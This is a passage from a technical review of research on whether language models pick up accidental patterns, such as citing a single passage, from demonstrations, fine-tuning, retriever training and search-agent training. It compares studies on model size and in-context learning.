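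Cheng and Zhang conclude that the demonstrations' outputs jointly store a template that includes the number of tokens. As evidence, they report that activations from a task in which the model writes a word twice transferred in 100% of cases to a task with two repetitions, but never to one with three or more.

If this is correct, a model might store "one number in brackets" in the same way. But the 100% figure probably means little, because if both tasks are to write a word twice, the model would give the "transferred" output without any swap. The most successful swap also goes from a task with one-word outputs to one with two-word outputs, so the outputs don't need the same number of words. Only 7 of the 56 task pairs transferred at least half the time.

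### Experiments that change the number of items

Nobody seems to have published an experiment that varies only the number of cited passages in the demonstrations. The nearest substitute is a small part of *Crafting In-context Examples according to LMs' Parametric Knowledge* (Lee, Atreya and colleagues, 2023). The researchers asked Llama 2 13B to answer questions with several correct answers from memory. Each prompt contained five demonstrations, which were also questions with several correct answers but showed only one answer each. For example, a question about who was president of the United States would come with one president's name.

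Llama 2 then gave only one answer to each test question, so it missed most of the correct answers. The test sets included QAMPARI, the source of the question about players drafted by the Brooklyn Nets. If a question has thirteen correct answers, giving just one of them results in an F1 of 0.14.

The model in Lee and colleagues' experiment copied a count of one, but it had more reason to do so than DoubleDipper's demonstrations give. Lee and colleagues showed it incomplete answers, so even an ideal reasoner could conclude that the user wanted just one. DoubleDipper's demonstrations cite everything their questions need. Lee and colleagues were comparing well-known answers with obscure ones, and they mention only in a footnote that the demonstrations gave single answers.

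Another of their results suggests that models don't simply copy the number of answers in the demonstrations. The model gave 1.5 more answers on average when the demonstrations listed the same answers in alphabetical order instead of random order.

Mamooler, Montariol and colleagues (2024), in *PICLe*, varied the number of items more systematically. They asked models to list all the chemicals, genes or diseases in a biomedical sentence. In some prompts, they randomly deleted items from the lists in the ten demonstrations. In others, they replaced items with wrong ones, which kept the lists the same length. They then computed the F1 of the altered lists against the correct ones. When demonstrations had the same F1, Mistral 7B did much better with longer lists, even if some of the items were wrong.

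We would expect this result if short lists teach a model to stop early, but it isn't proof, because Mamooler and colleagues report F1 and not the length of the model's lists. Deleting a chemical from a demonstration might also teach the model that such chemicals don't belong in the list. Like the demonstrations of Lee and colleagues, the shortened lists are incomplete, so they contradict the intended task instead of merely failing to test part of it.

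*Padding to k* (Barali and Paudel, 2026) reports a related experiment in which prompts stated the number of items instead of demonstrating it. Eight open-weight models had to extract items from real documents, and some prompts included a format specification that set a minimum higher than the number of items in the document. The minimum raised the share of lists that were too long from 34.5% to 55.4%. When the minimum was three and an email contained only one request, Qwen3.5-9B listed the request, a sentence of explanation and the sign-off, "Thanks, Alan".

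Gopher's "What's 6?" is similar, since in both cases the model seems to fill an expected slot with whatever text is available. But a stated minimum is an explicit request, whereas the number of items in a demonstration may be accidental. The experiment shows that models will adjust the number of items to meet a stated target, but not that they would infer a target from examples.

Barali and Paudel measure the effect as the number of items a model lists with the minimum, minus the number it lists for the same document without it. The same subtraction would work for comparing the number of passages a model cites after one-passage and two-passage demonstrations.

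## Does fine-tuning on one pattern do the same?

Fine-tuning on one pattern can also teach a model a rule that is too narrow. In the clearest example, a small model learned from a single template for questions about directions. It answered almost perfectly on three new templates but got every question wrong on two others, where the opposite rule applies. There is less evidence about retrieval. Researchers have trained retrievers with one or several correct passages per question, and search agents on chains of a single length or several lengths, but most of these experiments don't measure whether a system stops after one passage.

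### How a pattern enters the weights

For each fine-tuning example, the training program calculates how probable the model makes the desired output and turns this into a loss:

loss = −log p(desired output | input)

The program then adjusts the weights slightly to lower the loss, and usually goes through the dataset several times. If every example cites one passage, these adjustments make the model more likely to end its evidence line after one number. A model that followed the rule "cite what is needed" could reach the same low loss on these examples, so the training does not favour the intended rule.

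Fine-tuning stores this tendency in the model's weights, so unlike a pattern in a prompt, it remains when the prompt changes. A user can still ask for every relevant passage, but the request has to counteract the learned tendency.

### Trained on lakes, tested on islands

Andreakis, Blackwell and colleagues (2026), in *Can Small Language Models Be Fine-Tuned to Reliably Reason about Cardinal Directions?*, fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B, Google's one-billion-parameter model. They used a benchmark of 5,760 questions, 960 from each of six templates. In one question, somebody walks south along the east shore of a lake, and the model has to say which direction the lake is in. The answer is west, the opposite of the named shore. If the person is on the east shore of an island and the model has to give the direction of the sea, the answer is east, the same as the named shore.

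Before fine-tuning, the model got 4.38% of the questions right, below the 12.5% expected from guessing among eight directions. After fine-tuning on a random 78% of the benchmark, it scored 100%. The model could therefore learn the task when its training covered all six templates. The table shows the results when training covered fewer templates.

| Template | Correct answer | Trained on lake only | Trained on lake, park and island |
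|---|---|---|---|
| Lake | Opposite of the named side | In training | In training |
| Lake, then turning around | Opposite | Near perfect | 94.06% |
| Bandstand in a park | Opposite | Near perfect | In training |
| Road | Opposite | Near perfect | 13.96% |
| Sea around an island | Same as the named side | 0% | In training |
| Sea around an island, then turning around | Same | 0% | 75.00% |

The model trained only on the lake template scored 58.73% on the other five. It answered every question on the two island templates with the opposite of the correct direction, so it must have averaged about 98% on the other three. It had learned to reverse the named side whatever the question was about.

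This is a shortcut as Geirhos and colleagues define the term. As in the one-passage case, the training questions fit both the narrow rule and the intended one. But the lake-trained model failed completely on the island templates, while most models in DoubleDipper cited more than one passage at least sometimes.

### Why three templates were not enough

Adding the park and island templates to the training data gave the model examples of both rules. It then scored 61.01% on the three remaining templates, and its accuracy on road questions fell from near perfect to 13.96%, about the level of guessing.

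Always reversing the named side happened to be right for roads, but Andreakis and colleagues explain that the conflicting examples forced the model to stop doing so. The model then had to learn when not to reverse, and the training contained no road questions to show which rule applied to roads.

In another run, the model trained on every template except the road one and scored 100% on road questions. The researchers credit the park template, which shares the phrase "side of" with the road template. But the three-template training set also included the park template, and the model trained on that set failed on road questions. The larger set added only the two templates in which the person turns around. Both contain a clause that doesn't affect the answer, and road questions also have one, about the directions in which the road runs. Practice at ignoring such clauses may explain the higher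 score.

Other runs suggest that variety in the training questions matters only for features that affect the answer. Training without the verbs "unicycling" and "perambulating", or without the subject "She is", left accuracy at 100% on questions containing them. Leaving "north-east" and "south-west" out of the training questions lowered accuracy to 33.33% on questions containing those directions.

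Each result comes from a single training run, so small differences mean little. The falls to 0% and 13.96% are too large to dismiss for that reason, although repeated runs might give different exact figures.

### The same examples in a prompt

Andreakis and colleagues also put examples from each training set in a prompt, without changing the weights. They gave the model either 16 examples (two per answer direction) or 400 (fifty per direction). The table gives accuracy in percent for some of these tests.

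| Source of the examples | Tested on | No examples | 16 in prompt | 400 in prompt | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lake | Other five templates | 7.35 | 3.75 | 12.79 | 58.73 |
| Lake, park and island | Other three templates | 8.33 | 8.51 | 11.08 | 61.01 |
| All except road | Road | 1.98 | 2.71 | 4.69 | 100 |
| All six, without "She is" | "She is" questions | 7.40 | 2.60 | 9.79 | 100 |

With 16 lake examples, the prompted model's accuracy fell from 7.35% to 3.75%. This doesn't fit the researchers' explanation that the model learned a rigid shortcut from the lake examples and applied it to five templates that reverse the rule. Only the two island templates reverse it, so a model that had learned to reverse the named side would have scored 60% on the five templates, close to what the fine-tuned model achieved. The prompted model scored too low to have learned that rule.

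Uniformity may not explain the fall either, because accuracy fell by more, from 7.40% to 2.60%, with examples drawn from all six templates but without "She is". The low scores more likely come from the model's tendency to repeat directions from the question. Without examples, 71.62% of its wrong answers on the full benchmark repeated a direction in the question, usually the person's direction of travel. That direction is always wrong because the person moves along the shore, with the lake or sea to one side.

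The 400 lake examples raised accuracy to 12.79%, but this was no better than guessing. The model answered "south" to 3,380 of the 4,800 questions, even though the prompt contained the same number of examples for each answer. The examples took up about 14,000 tokens, which may have been too much for so small a model to use.

No prompt in any of the eleven settings produced more than 21.44% accuracy, even with varied examples. The model apparently learned little from prompts beyond how to format an answer, so it probably couldn't have learned the shortcut from them either. The comparison therefore shows that fine-tuning taught the shortcut, but not whether a more capable model would learn it from a prompt.

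### The dataset that reached 100%

The researchers then built a new training set with different verbs, people and places, including an oasis surrounded by sand. They extended it in four stages:

1. Questions in the form of the lake and island templates brought accuracy on the benchmark to 81.16%.
2. Adding different ways of saying that someone turns around brought five templates to 100%, including the road template, but left the park template at 0%.
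3. Adding reworded park questions, for a total of 107,520 examples, raised overall accuracy to 99.91%. All five remaining errors were on road questions with the verb "unicycling".
4. Adding reworded road questions raised accuracy to 100%.

Accuracy on the park template fell from near perfect after lake-only training to 0% at stage 2. As with roads, the model lost a correct answer it had reached through an overly simple rule. By analogy, adding a few comparison questions to a one-passage dataset might teach a model to cite two passages for comparisons, but not to follow a chain.

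The final dataset also brought three other models, with 0.8 to 2 billion parameters, to 100%. But Andreakis and colleagues added each kind of question after seeing the model fail on it, so the final score shows that their dataset covers these six templates and is little evidence of how a model would do on a seventh. They conclude that the model matches sentence patterns and has no general grasp of space.

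Fine-tuning also weakened unrelated abilities. On a set of easy school science questions, the original model scored 68.9%, while the eleven models from the main fine-tuning runs scored between 50.1% and 61.2%. The largest loss is almost 19 points, though the researchers call these losses minor.

A fine-tuned pattern can depend on the prompt. When the researchers left the usual instruction out of the training examples, one version scored 0% on the benchmark when tested with the instruction and 100% on the lake and island templates when tested without it. So a developer who fine-tunes a model on one-passage examples can't assume that the habit will appear under every prompt, or that changing the prompt will remove it.

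### How a passage retriever learns

A passage retriever selects passages for a language model to read, often from millions. A common design turns the question and each passage into vectors (lists of numbers), then calculates a score *s* for each passage from its vector and the question's vector. The retriever returns the highest-scoring passages.

Its training data consist of questions paired with correct passages. For a question *q* with one correct passage *p*⁺ and many wrong passages *p*⁻, the usual loss is:

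loss = −log [exp *s*(*q*, *p*⁺) / (exp *s*(*q*, *p*⁺) + sum of exp *s*(*q*, *p*⁻))]

The loss is low when the correct passage scores far above the wrong ones. Most of the "wrong" passages belong to other questions in the same batch, so one question may come with one correct passage and 255 wrong ones.

Such a retriever returns a list of fixed length, so it can't learn to stop after one passage, but it may learn to rank other necessary passages too low. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Training Dense Retrievers with Multiple Positive Passages* that when annotators label only one passage per question, training can treat other relevant passages as wrong and lower their scores.

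Training with one correct passage per question may also teach the retriever only one kind of match. Suppose that in every training pair, the passage mentions the person or place named in the question. The retriever would then learn to find passage 6 for the Graft-De Rijp question, but nothing in training would teach it to give a high score to passage 18, which never mentions the municipality. This follows from how the loss works, but the experiments below don't test it directly.

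### Several correct passages per question

In *Improving Dense Passage Retrieval with Multiple Positive Passages*, Chang (2025) trained retrievers with up to three correct passages per question. On TREC, a set of factual questions, accuracy among the top 20 passages was 80.4% with one correct passage per question, 83.9% with two and 83.6% with three. Among the top 100, it was 89.6%, 91.6% and 92.7%, respectively. Chang used a different loss from the usual one, but the two gave similar results with one correct passage, so the gains probably came from the additional passages.

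Results were also better than the standard retriever's on three of the other four datasets, but on SQuAD, top-20 accuracy fell from 63.2% to 52.7%. Chang suspects that too few SQuAD questions had three correct passages, since only 49.1% did. But having fewer extra passages should only have reduced the benefit, so this doesn't explain why the result was ten points worse than with one correct passage for every question.

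These results are only indirect evidence about multi-evidence questions. Chang counts a retrieval as successful if a retrieved passage contains the answer. Each additional training passage could answer the question on its own, whereas passages 6 and 18 each contain only part of the answer. A retriever could therefore score higher on Chang's measure without getting better at finding both parts.

Wang and colleagues ran a larger comparison in which a language model had labelled an average of 5.5 or 6.5 passages per question as correct, depending on the dataset. They found that the benefit of these passages depends on how the loss combines them.

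One option is to add up the probabilities of all the correct passages before taking the logarithm. Suppose a question has two correct passages, to which the retriever gives probabilities of 0.98 and 0.01. The loss is −log 0.99, or about 0.01, the same as if each passage had a probability of 0.495. This loss can therefore reward a retriever for finding just one passage, even when the training data includes several correct ones.

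Averaging the separate losses instead gives about 2.31 for the uneven split and 0.70 for the even one, so it favours finding both. But it also lowers the score of the best passage when that passage is much better than the others. A pairwise loss compares every correct passage with every wrong one and raises the scores of low-scoring correct passages the most.

Wang and colleagues tested the retrievers on HotpotQA without training them on it. They scored the results from 0 to 100, with relevant passages counting more when they ranked near the top.

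| Training method | HotpotQA score |
|---|---|
| One correct passage | 43.02 |
| Several, one picked at random each time | 42.20 |
| Several, averaged losses | 41.19 |
| Several, summed probabilities | 40.68 |
| Several, pairwise loss | 43.33 |

Three of the four methods did worse than training with one correct passage, and the best improved the score by only 0.31. The summed loss did worst, as expected if it lets a retriever concentrate on one passage. But the training questions came from web searches, and their extra passages were again mostly useful for the same question rather than steps in a chain. More labels of this kind don't seem to help much with questions that need two different passages.

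### Questions with many answers

An older result from Amouyal and colleagues seems to show the shortcut more directly. They trained systems on either Natural Questions, where each question has one short answer, or QAMPARI, where each has at least five. With passages from BM25, a keyword search method, a system trained only on Natural Questions had an answer F1 of 20.8 on QAMPARI, while one trained on QAMPARI had 31.0. With passages from a trained retriever, the scores were 8.4 and 32.8.

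Training on single answers would not necessarily have taught this system to give only one answer. The system read each passage separately and either gave one answer from it or marked it as irrelevant. Its final output combined the answers from all the passages, so it could list many answers even if every training question had only one.

With BM25, training on Natural Questions instead of QAMPARI lowered recall from 43.1 to 34.6 and precision from 30.7 to 19.3. The drop in both suggests a problem other than stopping too early. The system may have been worse at recognising irrelevant passages.

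Amouyal and colleagues also fine-tuned a retriever on QAMPARI with one correct and one wrong passage at a time. Its top 200 passages contained 30.2% of the evidence passages, while BM25's contained 55.6%. One-passage training might have contributed, but the researchers suspect that the retriever struggled with rare names. The systems are now obsolete, and the result doesn't show which explanation is right because the researchers didn't train a version with several correct passages per question.

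### Chains of three, or chains of one to three

Search agents can choose how many times to retrieve, which makes them more like a model that decides how many passages to cite. Chen, Zhou and Wu (2026), in *Learning to Route in Visual Space via Multi-Step Embedding Retrieval*, trained a system to search a collection of pictures. It starts with a picture of an object, finds another picture containing the same object, and uses something else in that picture as the clue for the next search. At each step, it can add a picture, go back or stop.

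One version was trained only on questions that need three retrievals, or hops, and another on questions that need one, two or three. The table gives their success rates when the instructions describe each step and the collection contains dead ends.

| Hops needed | Three-hop training | Mixed training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67.3% | 99.7% |
| 2 | 45.0% | 90.0% |
| 3 | 48.0% | 76.3% |
| 4 | 1.0% | 1.0% |

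Mixed training helped even on three-hop questions, which the other version had specialised in. When the instructions were vague, however, three-hop training did better on three-hop questions at four of the five difficulty levels, in one case by 56.2% to 29.2%. Three of those four levels had only about 50 questions each, but the results suggest that mixed training doesn't always help.

Chen and colleagues didn't let the three-hop version stop until it had retrieved at least as many pictures as the question needed, while the mixed version could stop after any retrieval. The table therefore can't show whether three-hop training teaches a system to stop at the right point without help.

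The safeguard makes no difference on one-hop questions, because both versions could stop after one picture, yet the three-hop version still did much worse on them. Its success on these questions rose from 67.3% to 96.7% when a language model used it as a search tool and chose from the pictures it returned. The three-hop version had probably often found the correct picture and continued past it, but this is not certain because the language model could also search again.

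If so, the system made the opposite mistake from a model that cites one passage when it needs two. This mistake resembles Gopher's unnecessary question about 6 + 2, since both systems continued a familiar procedure when fewer steps would have been enough.

Four-hop questions are closer to the one-passage problem because they need more steps than any training example. Both versions almost always failed them. Stopping early can't be the whole explanation, because the three-hop version scored 0% even when the researchers made it retrieve at least four pictures. The four-hop test also used a larger collection with more distractors, so the extra hop wasn't the only source of difficulty.

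### Search agents trained on single-hop questions

Search-R1, a method from 2025, trains a language model to write search queries, read the results, and decide whether to search again or answer. It uses reinforcement learning, in which the model makes several attempts at a question and training makes the more successful attempts more likely. A common version calculates an advantage for each attempt:

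advantage = (reward − mean reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

The mean and standard deviation are calculated across all attempts at the same question. If the reward depends only on the final answer, a correct attempt that used one search has the same advantage as a correct attempt that used two.

Fine-tuning on examples that all show one search directly makes a second search less likely. Reinforcement learning on single-hop questions would seldom reward a second search, but wouldn't necessarily penalise it either. The habit of searching only once might therefore be weaker after reinforcement learning, unless the reward also favours short attempts.

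A limited literature search found no experiment that trains a Search-R1-style agent only on single-hop questions and then counts its searches on multi-hop questions. Training data usually mix the two kinds. *Improving Search Agent with One Line of Code* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) follows Search-R1 in combining Natural Questions with HotpotQA. *SIGHT* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses 6,000 questions from Natural Questions and 12,000 from HotpotQA.

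*R1-Searcher* (2025) describes the reverse case, an agent trained on 8,148 questions from two multi-hop datasets, HotpotQA and 2Wiki. The agent also did well on multi-hop datasets it was not trained on. This is evidence about transfer between multi-hop datasets, but not about transfer from single-hop to multi-hop questions.

Agents with mixed training search more when questions need more evidence. Zhong and colleagues report that a Search-R1 agent with 3 billion parameters averaged 1.64 searches on single-hop datasets and 2.58 on multi-hop ones. For questions that needed at least three hops, a Search-R1 agent averaged 3.42.

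An agent that searches more doesn't always find more evidence, because it can repeat itself. Zhong and colleagues' agent averaged only 2.21 searches on questions with three or more hops, yet answered 31.98% correctly, compared with 25.36% for Search-R1. Each search returned three documents, so one search could find evidence for more than one step. A test of the shortcut should therefore count the necessary passages an agent finds as well as its searches.

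An agent can also stop after one search for reasons unrelated to single-hop training. Han, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Can David Beat Goliath?*, trained agents with only 144 attempts per update. With so few attempts, a small agent rarely finds all the evidence for a multi-hop question, so training seldom rewards it for searching repeatedly. Agents with 1.5 billion parameters, trained with three existing methods, averaged 0.00, 0.45 and 1.11 searches on multi-hop questions.

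A method designed to avoid this problem raised the average to 3.13 searches. Han and colleagues started with four examples of successful searches and rewarded the agent for finding evidence even when its answer was wrong. With a 7-billion-parameter model and the same number of attempts, two of the existing methods produced agents that averaged 1.92 and 2.40 searches.

If an agent trained only on Natural Questions stopped after one search on MuSiQue, its single-hop training questions would be only one possible cause. Testing this would require a second agent trained on multi-hop questions, with the same starting model, reward and number of attempts. If only the first agent stopped early, the training questions would be the likely cause. If both did, the problem would probably lie in the model or the training method.

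## Are small models more prone to it than large ones?

Small models are not consistently more prone to this shortcut than large ones. On DoubleDipper's True/False questions, one-passage demonstrations helped the two smallest models and probably the two largest, and harmed the four in between. In several other experiments, larger models followed accidental patterns more than smaller ones, though the very largest sometimes recovered. A model's training seems to matter at least as much as its size.

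### The case for larger models

There are good reasons to expect larger models to do better. "Cite exactly one passage" is a plausible rule only to a learner that ignores how many passages each question needs, and a larger model may be better at judging that from the question's wording. It may also start with a stronger expectation that users want complete evidence, and it is more likely to find the second passage. But a small model that can't find the second passage could look as if it had learned the shortcut.

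Some recent evidence supports the claim. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested two sizes of OLMo3, an open model family, on prompts in which the demonstrations' answers follow a simple pattern. In some prompts the answers are all the same. For example, three algebra problems with the answer 83 come before one whose answer is 16. In others the answers count upwards (1, 2, 3) before a question whose answer is 8 instead of 4. The 7-billion-parameter model tended strongly to continue the pattern, and stayed near 0% on a letter-counting task throughout its training. The 32-billion-parameter model solved the actual problem more often.

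The larger model was unstable, however. On the counting-up prompts, its accuracy was 81% after 2.17 trillion tokens of training, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. Anyone testing only the middle version would have concluded that the large model always copies. Also, counting letters is hard for language models, so the smaller model may have copied on some tasks because it couldn't do them.

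### DoubleDipper's models in order of size

Cattan and colleagues contrast commercial models with open ones, but do not claim that large models generalise better than small ones. The table below lists their eight models in approximate order of size. It shows each model's average evidence F1 on the three True/False sets when given only the instruction, and how much that average changed when demonstrations were added.

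| Model | Parameters | True/False, instruction only | Change, True/False | Change, natural multi-evidence questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 2 billion | 37.5 | +6.2 | +2.5 |
| Gemini Nano | 1.8 or 3.25 billion | 71.7 | +1.9 | +1.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 7 billion | 37.8 | −11.0 | +0.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 billion | 73.7 | −14.0 | +9.2 |
| Gemma 9B | 9 billion | 57.6 | −12.7 | +0.1 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | About 47 billion | 59.1 | −4.6 | −1.0 |
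| Gemini Flash | Unpublished | 77.8 | +5.4 | +2.9 |
| Gemini Pro | Unpublished | 86.0 | +6.6 | −1.4 |

Google released Gemini 1.0 Nano in two sizes, and Cattan and colleagues don't say which they used. Nano is among the smallest models in the experiment at either size, so the commercial models were not all large. Google has not published the sizes of Flash and Pro, and Flash could be smaller than Mixtral, which uses only about 13 billion of its parameters for each token.

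The losses in the table are among the mid-sized models, and only for the True/False questions, so they are not evidence that small models are the most prone to the shortcut. On natural questions, the changes show no clear relation to size.

Models from the same company don't show a consistent trend either. On the True/False sets, Gemma 9B lost 12.7 points while Gemma 2B gained 6.2. Mixtral, however, lost less than the smaller Mistral 7B, and Gemini Pro gained slightly more than Flash.

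### Room to gain

Gemma 2B's low starting score left room for improvement, but it doesn't explain the gain well, because the demonstrations affected models with similar starting scores very differently. Gemma 2B and Mistral 7B started within half a point of each other on the True/False sets, but Gemma gained 6.2 points and Mistral lost 11.0. Gemini Nano and Llama started two points apart, and Nano gained slightly while Llama lost 14.0. On the natural questions, Llama and Mistral both started at about 56.5, but Llama gained 9.2 points and Mistral gained 0.3.

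A model's room for improvement may matter more when comparing models within a single family. *Few-Shot Degradation Is Not What It Seems* (2026) reports how demonstrations affected the performance of three sizes of Qwen3, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba. On one classification task, the 8-billion-parameter model improved by 37.3 points, the 14-billion one by 35.0 and the 32-billion one by 14.7. On a legal task, the changes were +9.7, −0.5 and +1.5. The paper suggests that larger Qwen models extract less useful information from demonstrations. But a larger model may also do better without demonstrations and so have less to gain from them.

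Gemma 2B also wrote the demonstrations, which might have made them easier for it to follow. Cattan and colleagues tested this indirectly by having each of the other models use demonstrations it had written itself. Average answer scores rose for four models and fell for three, with changes ranging from −2.4 to +1.4 points. Writing its own demonstrations is therefore unlikely to have helped Gemma 2B much, although these are answer scores, not evidence scores.

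### Training can matter more than size

Models of different sizes usually also differ in training data and in how developers taught them to follow instructions. *From Copying to Composition* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) shows how much these differences can matter. Each prompt defines endings for made-up words: "-il" for small, "-or" for big, "-um" for one and "-nak" for many. The prompt then gives three of the four combinations, including "zud-or-um" for one big zud, and the model has to write the word for many big wugs. The correct answer is "wug-or-nak", but a model that copies the ending of the closest example writes "wug-or-um".

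Of the 17 models tested, six clearly preferred the copied answer, eight the correct one, and three were undecided. Pythia-12B, an open model from 2023, copied the answer, while Qwen3-1.7B, with about a seventh as many parameters, applied the definitions.

The researchers also tested saved versions of OLMo-2-7B from different points in its training. At first, the closest example influenced the answer more than the word "many" in the question did. This reversed between 336 and 630 billion tokens of training, but the model's accuracy did not rise above guessing until about 1.5 trillion. The model thus went from copying to following the question with no change in size.

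Yang and colleagues trained a small model, SmolLM2-360M, to give almost no attention to the misleading ending. This stopped the model from copying, but it still never produced the correct word.

### Hindsight neglect

*Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes the eleven winning tasks from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest to find tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones. In one, called hindsight neglect, the demonstrations are all correct but share an accidental pattern.

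The task is to judge whether somebody was right to take a bet. In one demonstration, Michael has a 91% chance of losing $900 and a 9% chance of winning $5. He plays and loses, and the answer is no. In another, David has a 30% chance of losing $5 and a 70% chance of winning $250. He wins, and the answer is yes. In all ten demonstrations in the prompt, good bets win and bad bets lose.

The real question breaks this pattern. David now has a 94% chance of losing $50 and a 6% chance of winning $5, and he happens to win. The expected value of the bet, its average result over many plays, is:

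0.06 × $5 − 0.94 × $50 = −$46.70

David was therefore wrong to play, but a model that had learned "winning means the decision was right" would answer that he was right. That rule and the correct one both fit every demonstration, just as "cite one passage" and "cite what is needed" both fit DoubleDipper's demonstrations.

The smallest models scored about 50%, the same as guessing. Accuracy fell well below 50% as models grew, so the larger ones were consistently wrong. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that small models could neither do the task nor pick up the accidental pattern, while larger ones could use the pattern.

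The pattern in the demonstrations may not be the only cause. People often judge decisions by their results, and a model could have learned to do so from its training text.

The trend reversed in even larger models. In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) tested four sizes of Google's PaLM model. They also tried adding one solved test question to the prompt, either with only its answer or with the reasoning written out.

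| Prompt | 1B | 8B | 62B | 540B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original ten demonstrations | 46.7% | 20.0% | 44.8% | 88.3% |
| Plus a solved test question | 54.0% | 14.0% | 61.3% | 86.7% |
| Plus a solved test question with reasoning | 54.9% | 56.5% | 90.8% | 97.1% |

With the original prompt, the 8-billion-parameter model was wrong four times out of five, while the largest was usually right. The smallest model had also trained on about a twentieth as much text as the others, so comparing it with the next size up doesn't isolate the effect of size.

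In the solved question, the outcome and the expected value disagree, which rules out judging by outcome. This seems to have helped the 62-billion-parameter model but not the 8-billion-parameter one. When the solved question also included its reasoning, the larger model was right 90.8% of the time. Apparently it could judge the bets but did not do so reliably with the original prompt.

The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) includes a graph in which accuracy falls from one model to the next across three sizes of GPT-3 and then GPT-3.5, but GPT-4 gets every question right. McKenzie and colleagues note that GPT-4 may differ from its predecessors in more than size.

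Another prize task, repetitive algebra, shows that the effect of size can differ between model families. Nine demonstrations have the answer 39, a tenth has the answer 35, and the correct answer to the actual question is 39. In the Anthropic, GPT-3 and Gopher families, larger models did worse, apparently because they copied the most recent answer. PaLM improved steadily with size, from 22.0% to 90.6%. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that the families may differ because their training data did.

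### "Lazy learners"

Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners*, gave models prompts with four labelled texts, such as film reviews, as demonstrations. They added a trigger, either a common word or the sentence "This is a shortcut.", to the texts with one of the labels. They then added the same trigger to test texts with a different label. A model that had linked the trigger to the first label would get these test texts wrong.

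They tested two sizes of GPT-2 and four of OPT, a family of open models from Meta. The table gives averages over three sentiment datasets, calculated from the published scores.

| Model | Accuracy without triggers | Drop with a word | Drop with a sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 base | 51.1% | 1.0 | 18.3 |
| GPT-2 large | 62.3% | 33.7 | 50.2 |
| OPT-1.3B | 87.8% | 9.9 | 29.7 |
| OPT-2.7B | 85.3% | 6.1 | 34.4 |
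| OPT-6.7B | 90.0% | 8.8 | 31.0 |
| OPT-13B | 93.3% | 20.2 | 33.2 |

Tang and colleagues conclude that larger models are more likely to use shortcuts, but their numbers support this only weakly. GPT-2 base was already guessing, so it had little accuracy to lose. Among the OPT models, the word trigger reduced accuracy most in the largest one, but the drops did not grow with size across the three smaller ones. With the sentence trigger, the drops were similar at all four sizes, and OPT-13B kept the highest accuracy, at about 60%. GPT-2 large, which is smaller than any of the OPT models, had the biggest drops.

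The study shows that models with up to 13 billion parameters can pick up an accidental pattern from four demonstrations. Accuracy changed by only a few points when the triggers were in the demonstrations but not in the test texts, so the triggers did not just make the demonstrations harder to understand.

### Demonstrations against prior knowledge

A model that relies more on its demonstrations should be better at learning an unusual task from them, but also more likely to copy their accidental patterns. Research from 2023 and 2024 suggests that larger models rely on them more. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023), Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues reversed the labels in demonstrations, so that positive reviews were labeled "negative" and vice versa. They scored answers against the original labels, so a model that followed the demonstrations would score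 below 50%.

When all the labels were reversed, the accuracy of text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, which means it mostly followed the demonstrations. Small models hardly changed their answers, and their accuracy rarely fell below 50%. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) notes that small models have trouble adopting reversed labels even after hundreds of examples.

Size is again only part of the explanation. The largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters, did not follow the reversed labels, so Jerry Wei and colleagues counted it as "small". PaLM's accuracy fell as low as 31%, but versions given extra training on instructions never scored below chance, even at 540 billion parameters. The instruction training apparently made the models rely more on what they had already learned about the labels.

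Shi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?*, offer a mathematical explanation based on highly simplified models. In their analysis, a small model learns to use only the features that matter for the most common tasks, while a larger one also covers less important features. The larger model can therefore do more tasks, but it is also more sensitive to irrelevant variation in the demonstrations. In one setting, the expected effect of this noise on the two models has the ratio:

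small model's noise / large model's noise = (ν₁ + 1) / (ν₂ + 1)

Here the small model covers 2^ν₁ features and the large one 2^ν₂. If the small model covers two features and the large one eight, the ratio is 2/4, so the small model picks up half as much noise.

The researchers repeated the reversed-label test on Llama models with up to 70 billion parameters, and the larger ones again changed their answers more. But following reversed labels isn't necessarily a mistake, because the demonstrations consistently show what the user wants. Three one-passage demonstrations don't show how the user wants harder questions handled. These results suggest that larger models could be more sensitive to the one-passage pattern, but don't show that they would adopt it as a rule.

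### When demonstrations correct a habit

Greater sensitivity to demonstrations can also help a model. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, studied models that answer questions about pictures. Such a model often answers that a peacock pictured with three legs has two, because real peacocks have two. The researchers gave the model demonstrations with varied answers, such as a dog with five legs and a parrot with two, to show that the task was to count the visible legs.

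The researchers tested versions of Qwen3-VL with 2 to 235 billion parameters on five tasks, including counting legs and naming colours. Sixteen demonstrations improved accuracy on the unusual pictures by 15.1 points for the 32-billion-parameter model and 27.2 for the largest. On ordinary pictures, accuracy changed by only −1.6 and +2.9 points. The 4- and 8-billion-parameter models gained less, and their gains were less concentrated on the unusual pictures. When the researchers shuffled the labels, the small models' answers barely changed, which suggests that these models made little use of the content of the demonstrations.

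With demonstrations, the 8-billion-parameter model got worse at judging which way an object faces, losing 11.5 points on the unusual pictures. The two larger models gained at least 21 points each.

Demonstrations did not reliably help the models count between 8 and 16 simple shapes, a task that was hard for them. For pictures of 10 or 15 shapes, accuracy was lower with demonstrations than without. Two-passage demonstrations would therefore probably do little to help a model that can't find the second passage.

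The demonstrations in this study were deliberately varied, with a balanced mix of answers, so the results don't show what uniform demonstrations would do. A large model that learns more from good demonstrations might also learn more from misleading ones.

### A possible reconciliation

These results would be less contradictory if three abilities grew with model size at different rates: detecting a pattern in the demonstrations, ignoring it when it doesn't fit the question, and doing the task that the pattern would replace. None of the studies tested this conjecture directly.

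On this view, demonstrations harm an answer when a model could otherwise have got it right, detects the pattern and fails to resist it. If these are independent, then:

probability of harm = ability × detection × (1 − resistance)

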